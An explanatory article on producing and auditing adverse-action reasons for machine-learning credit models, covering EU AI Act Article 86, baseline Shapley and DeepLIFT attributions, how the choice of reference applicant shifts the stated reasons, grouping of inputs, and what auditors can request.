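Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. If an organisation uses a high-risk AI system in a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask the organisation what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

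The starting date of this right is less clear than that of the other duties. An amendment in 2026 postponed the main rules for such systems to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the postponement covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in a postponed section. Until the starting date is settled, applicants can more safely rely on the GDPR and the ruling in C-203/22.

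### Dividing the gap to an approved applicant

A group at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a full procedure for finding the reasons. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start with a model that predicts the probability of default, $p$. They choose an approved reference $x^A$ for the declined applicant $x^D$ and divide the difference in log-odds between them:

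$$\log \frac{p(x^D)}{1 - p(x^D)} - \log \frac{p(x^A)}{1 - p(x^A)} = \sum_k C_k$$

They prefer log-odds to probabilities because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. If a sigmoid converts the loan network's score to a probability, the score is already the log-odds. With the approved applicant (1, 0, 2) as the reference, the difference in log-odds to divide among the inputs is again 5.

Nair and colleagues divide the difference in output between the applicant and a reference case using baseline Shapley values, which fill in missing inputs from the reference case. The calculation needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for models that are not networks. The declined applicant's inputs receive contributions of (2, 2.5, 0.5), compared with (2, 2.67, 0.33) under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. Both methods rank the inputs in the same order, so the applicant would get the same notice.

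For a small model, baseline Shapley is the better choice. Reorganising the network without changing its outputs can alter the Rescale contributions but not the baseline Shapley ones. Baseline Shapley requires $2^K$ runs of the network for $K$ inputs, or 8 for the loan network. Nair and colleagues consider it practical for up to about 20 inputs, which takes about a million runs, and recommend combining inputs when there are more. Backward propagation is worthwhile when a model has hundreds of inputs that the lender cannot sensibly combine, or when the lender's score depends on another company's network.

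### Choosing the approved applicants

Nair and colleagues discuss several options for the reference without settling on one. They say it is common practice to set every input to its best or nearly best value, and suggest that a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. The lender could also use the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan, or the nearest such point that the applicant can reach by changing only some inputs.

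Their worked example shows the effect of a very favourable reference. They simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten inputs, trained a neural network, and declined anyone with a predicted default probability above 25%. The reference had a probability of 1.6%, and one declined applicant had a probability of 29.4%. In log-odds, this applicant was 0.22 above the cutoff and 3.24 above the reference. About 93% of the difference that the contributions divide therefore lies between the reference and the cutoff, and only 7% lies between the cutoff and the applicant.

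Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cutoff. A notice should explain why the lender declined an application instead of approving it, so it should show the applicant where the application fell short of the standard. The CFPB's comparison with applicants who only just passed also supports using a reference near the cutoff.

This is good advice, but it can go wrong if the lender uses a single applicant as the reference. Of the two approved applicants used so far, (1, 1, 2) is closer to the cutoff, with a score of −1. The contributions against this reference are (2, 0, 1), so the lender would name debt and credit history and leave out missed payments. But if the missed payment was a recording error, correcting it alone would lower the score to −1 and the applicant would get the loan. Changing only debt to the reference's one unit would give a score of 0, and changing only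 credit history to its two units would give 1. The lender would still decline the applicant in both cases.

Missed payments vanish because both applicants have one. By picking the right approved applicant, the lender can remove any of the three reasons in the same way:

| Approved reference | Its score | Baseline Shapley contributions | Reason that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | −3 | (2, 2.5, 0.5) | None |
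| (1, 1, 2) | −1 | (2, 0, 1) | Missed payments |
| (2, 0, 2) | −1 | (0, 2.5, 0.5) | Debt |
| (1, 0, 1) | −3 | (2, 3, 0) | Credit history |

Averaging over many approved applicants near the cutoff fixes this. Even averaging over only the two with a score of −1 gives (1, 1.25, 0.75), which restores all three reasons and puts missed payments first. The Rescale rule gives (1, 1.33, 0.67), which keeps the same order.

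### How often the reference changes the main reason

A lender that averages over a sample of applicants still has to decide which applicants belong in it. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much this choice matters. (Agus Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure.) The researchers simulated credit records, so they knew every applicant's true risk, and trained a model made of many small decision trees. The model declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five repetitions, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each declined applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed.

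They chose the 50 reference applicants either at random from everyone just below the cutoff or by taking those whose records the model treated as most similar to the declined applicant's. Both methods are reasonable, but switching from the random sample to the similar applicants changed the main reason for 32% of the declined applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk while keeping the same reference applicants changed it for only about 7%.

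In one case, an applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. The gap in log-odds was almost the same under both choices:

| Reference applicants | Total gap | Late payments | Card and similar credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample near the cutoff | 1.76 | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Most similar applicants near the cutoff | 1.75 | 0.61 | 1.14 |

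People in the random sample used as much of their credit as the applicant did, but had fewer late payments. The similar applicants had all paid late at some time, but used only 27% of their credit on average. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. The 32% also comes from a simulation with strong built-in interactions, so a lender should measure the figure for its own model.

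*Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (Modarres, Louie and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study at the US bank Capital One, had pointed to the same problem with real credit records. The researchers trained a small neural network on home equity credit line applications that the credit-scoring company FICO had published. They explained its predictions with DeepLIFT and integrated gradients while varying the reference. Changing the reference could affect an explanation as much as changing the applicant. When they used only references on the decision boundary instead of random ones, the standard deviation of the contributions fell from 0.002 to 0.001 for both methods.

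Modarres and colleagues also found that the most intuitive references can be poor choices. Their network gave the average applicant a 59% probability of being a bad risk, and someone with no credit history a probability of almost 100%. A lender that used the average applicant as its reference would explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with someone it would also have refused. The CFPB accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, but with a model like this one, that comparison does not show how the applicant differed from someone the lender would approve.

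A lender can reasonably prefer the random sample near the cutoff for its own notices, because that sample is closer to the CFPB's comparison with applicants who just passed. Similar applicants also tend to share the declined applicant's worst features, and comparing against them leaves any shared features out of the explanation.

### Effects that two factors produce together

Even with a fixed reference, the lender has to decide how to rank factors that count against an applicant only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise them by 3 and credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently.

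| Factor | Baseline Shapley contribution | Fall if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, baseline Shapley selects late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score more. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit incorrectly, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

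Ranking factors by their separate effects can also fail because of saturation. If a model adds a single penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, the notice would mention neither, because improving one alone would not remove the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that baseline Shapley values need further justification before a lender uses them to rank reasons, but they do not propose a replacement.

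A practical compromise is to rank factors by contribution and then test each one alone. If replacing one factor with typical values from approved applicants would have reversed the decision, the lender should name that factor even if its contribution is small. This protects applicants with errors in their records. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* points out that notices are part of a wider legal framework for challenging decisions based on inaccurate data. The commentary's figure of four reasons is advice, so the lender can give a fifth when that factor could have changed the decision.

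### Grouping and ranking

Credit records often contain several measurements of the same thing. The second declined applicant that Nair and colleagues describe had a predicted default probability of 85.8%. The four largest contributions were 1.85 for accounts at least 30 days past due, 1.71 for the amount past due, 1.57 for the age of the credit record, and 0.98 for another count of overdue accounts. A notice listing these four reasons would have cited late payment three times.

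They therefore combined the ten inputs into five groups and treated each group as a single input, changing all its members at once. Late payments then contributed 4.48, or 76% of the difference, and the age of the credit record contributed 1.79, or 30%. (The total exceeds 100% because the balances counted slightly in the applicant's favour.) The lender has to recalculate the contributions after grouping, because adding up the three separate contributions for late payments would have given 4.55 instead of 4.48, and the contribution of credit age also changed.

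Grouping also avoids some impossible applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov keep the credit limit, the balance and the share of the limit in use together, because the share is the balance divided by the limit. Changing only one of the three would create a record that nobody could have. Grouping reduces the number of runs too. Their six groups need 64 runs for each reference applicant, or 3,200 for 50 of them.

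After grouping, the lender drops the negative contributions, which counted in the applicant's favour, and ranks the positive ones. It also needs a minimum size for a contribution to count as a principal reason. US law sets no figure, so the lender should choose one before it sees any results. The declined applicant's contributions of 1, 1.25 and 0.75 are close enough that the lender should name all three.

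### Wording the reasons

Grouping inputs can hide the information that the applicant needs. If the "revolving credit" group has the largest contribution, the applicant's balance may be too high or the credit limit too low. The lender has to check the individual inputs in the group before writing the notice. In Sudjianto and Burakov's case, the similar approved applicants had almost the same credit limit but half the balance, so "share of available credit in use" would be a fair description.

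For the loan network, the reasons could read:

- number of missed payments (your record shows one)
- amount of debt (two units)
- length of credit history (one unit)

US law does not require the values in brackets, but they let the applicant spot an error immediately. The lender should not add that missed payments accounted for 42% of the network's decision. That figure depends on the sample of approved applicants, and most applicants would take it for a fact about themselves.

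For a European applicant, the lender can also explain whether different data would have changed the decision. With everything else the same, the loan would have been approved if the applicant had missed no payments, or had debt of just under one unit. A longer credit history alone would not have been enough. These results come from running the network again, not from the contributions, so they don't depend on which reference the lender chose. They apply only to this decision, and the same changes may not lead to approval next time.

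An accurate reason can sound absurd. The applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's case had a credit history of more than 24 years, yet its length counted against the applicant when compared with the random sample near the cutoff. They had built an unusual pattern into the simulation, in which new borrowers who used much of their credit were safer than established ones. A lender whose model had learned such a pattern would have to give the long credit history as a reason if it was a principal one.

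It is better to prevent this during training. Nair and colleagues argue that a credit model should be monotone wherever experts expect it to be, so that, for example, more late payments never lower the predicted risk. In their simulation, this restriction did not reduce accuracy. For customers not included in the training data, the probability that the network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter was 0.797 with the restriction and 0.787 without it. They also want the prediction to change smoothly, because some models divide each input into bands and their predictions jump from one band to the next. Two nearly identical applicants can then get very different scores, and no list of reasons would satisfy the one the lender refused. The loan network meets both conditions.

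### Scores from another company

Many lenders feed a credit score from another company into their own model. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US lender that used such a score must disclose it, together with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. According to the CFPB's commentary, these factors do not replace the reasons for the refusal, so a lender needs both lists and should not copy one into the other.

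Chen and colleagues tested what happens when companies pass contributions back through the whole chain. They used the same FICO records and divided the 22 inputs among a simulated fraud model, a credit model and a bank model, which also received the other two models' scores. Explaining the bank model alone showed mainly that the fraud and credit scores were important, which tells an applicant very little. Passing the contributions back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last late payment.

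The experiment covered 1,000 applicants, each explained by comparison with 100 reference applicants. In a deletion test on the five most important inputs, the method did about as well as the best methods that need access to every model, and it was several orders of magnitude faster. This is the strongest case for backward propagation in lending, because methods that need access to every model can't be used when the companies keep their models secret.

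But without the other company's model, the lender can check only that the contributions it gets back add up to the amount it sent. It has to trust how that company divided the amount.

### Testing the tools on credit models

Modarres and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods find the right inputs. They trained a logistic regression, a simple additive model, on the same records as their neural network and treated its weights as the correct answer. Integrated gradients found all of the regression's seven most important inputs, DeepLIFT found six, and LIME found two. The methods ranked the inputs in different orders.

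The agreement is encouraging, but the test has a basic flaw. A method that described the network perfectly could still disagree with the logistic regression, which is a different model. Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the differences came from errors in the explanations or from interactions the network had learned. Both models classified 73% of new cases correctly, so on these records a lender would have gained no accuracy from the network and could have read the reasons directly from the simpler model.

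Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, ran a much larger evaluation with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. The team built a range of credit models and applied tools from seven companies and several open-source tools to them. According to FinRegLab, one analysis checked whether different tools produced consistent results for the same question about the same model. A shorter paper with the same title lists the criteria as fidelity, consistency and usability.

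It is sensible to distinguish fidelity from consistency, because two tools that use the same unsuitable reference can give applicants matching but unhelpful reasons. A lender buying such a tool should therefore find out which reference it uses before checking how well its reasons match those from other tools.

### A lender that picks the method can pick the reasons

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, a 2022 paper by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, raises a more fundamental objection. Shanklin and colleagues cite it for the point that explanations produced after a decision are ambiguous, and that the company giving them can choose ones that are hard to contest. The lender and the declined applicant have opposing interests, and the lender controls the model, the explanation method and the reference.

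A lender that would rather not discuss missed payments can easily keep them out of the explanation of the loan network's decision by comparing the applicant with someone who also missed one. The contributions still add up to the difference in scores, and they still change when random weights replace the trained ones. Everything in the notice is also true, because debt and credit history did count against the applicant.

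The same trick can hide discrimination. If a model used the applicant's sex as an input, a lender that compared women only with approved women would always find that sex contributed zero. Lawmakers introduced the notice to make lenders reveal the real basis of their decisions, and it would then fail to do that.

A lender that chooses its score, attribution method, reference sample and grouping before it explains any refusals can't tailor the reasons to one applicant. It can still choose options that suit it on average, so someone outside the lender has to check those choices. Applicants can't check them because they see only their own notice.

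### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs enough information to reproduce any notice from the beginning. For each refusal, the lender should keep the version of the model, the inputs as it recorded them, the score and the cutoff, the reference applicants, the contributions before and after grouping, and the final wording. The auditor can then ask for the following:

1. **The written procedure and its date.** It should cover the score, attribution method, reference sample, groups, and the rule for deciding which contributions count as principal reasons. The auditor should ask about every change since then, and whether the lender tried other versions first.
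2. **A rerun of a random sample of refusals.** The contributions should match the records and add up to the difference in scores, and the notice should match the contributions.
3. **The same refusals with other reasonable choices.** The auditor should try other reference samples and at least one other attribution method, and report how often the main reason changes. If it changes as often as the 32% in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the lender should not present one reason as clearly the most important.
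4. **Single corrections that would have reversed the decision.** The auditor should list these for each applicant and check whether the notice mentions them. On the loan network, this would immediately expose the notice that omits missed payments.
5. **Inputs that rarely appear in notices.** An input that strongly affects the score but almost never becomes a reason may have disappeared because of the reference or the grouping. Protected characteristics, and inputs closely related to them, deserve particular attention.
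6. **The rest of the decision process.** This includes automatic refusals, decisions by loan officers, and scores from other companies. The auditor should confirm that the reasons come from the step at which the application failed.
7. **A test with known reasons.** The lender's dry run on an artificial model should include the wording of the notices, which should name the inputs that model uses and no others.

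The auditor needs access to the model itself for most of these checks. If the lender refuses because of trade secrets, the procedure from C-203/22 can work even outside Europe. The lender shows the model to an authority or a court, which can examine it without publishing it.
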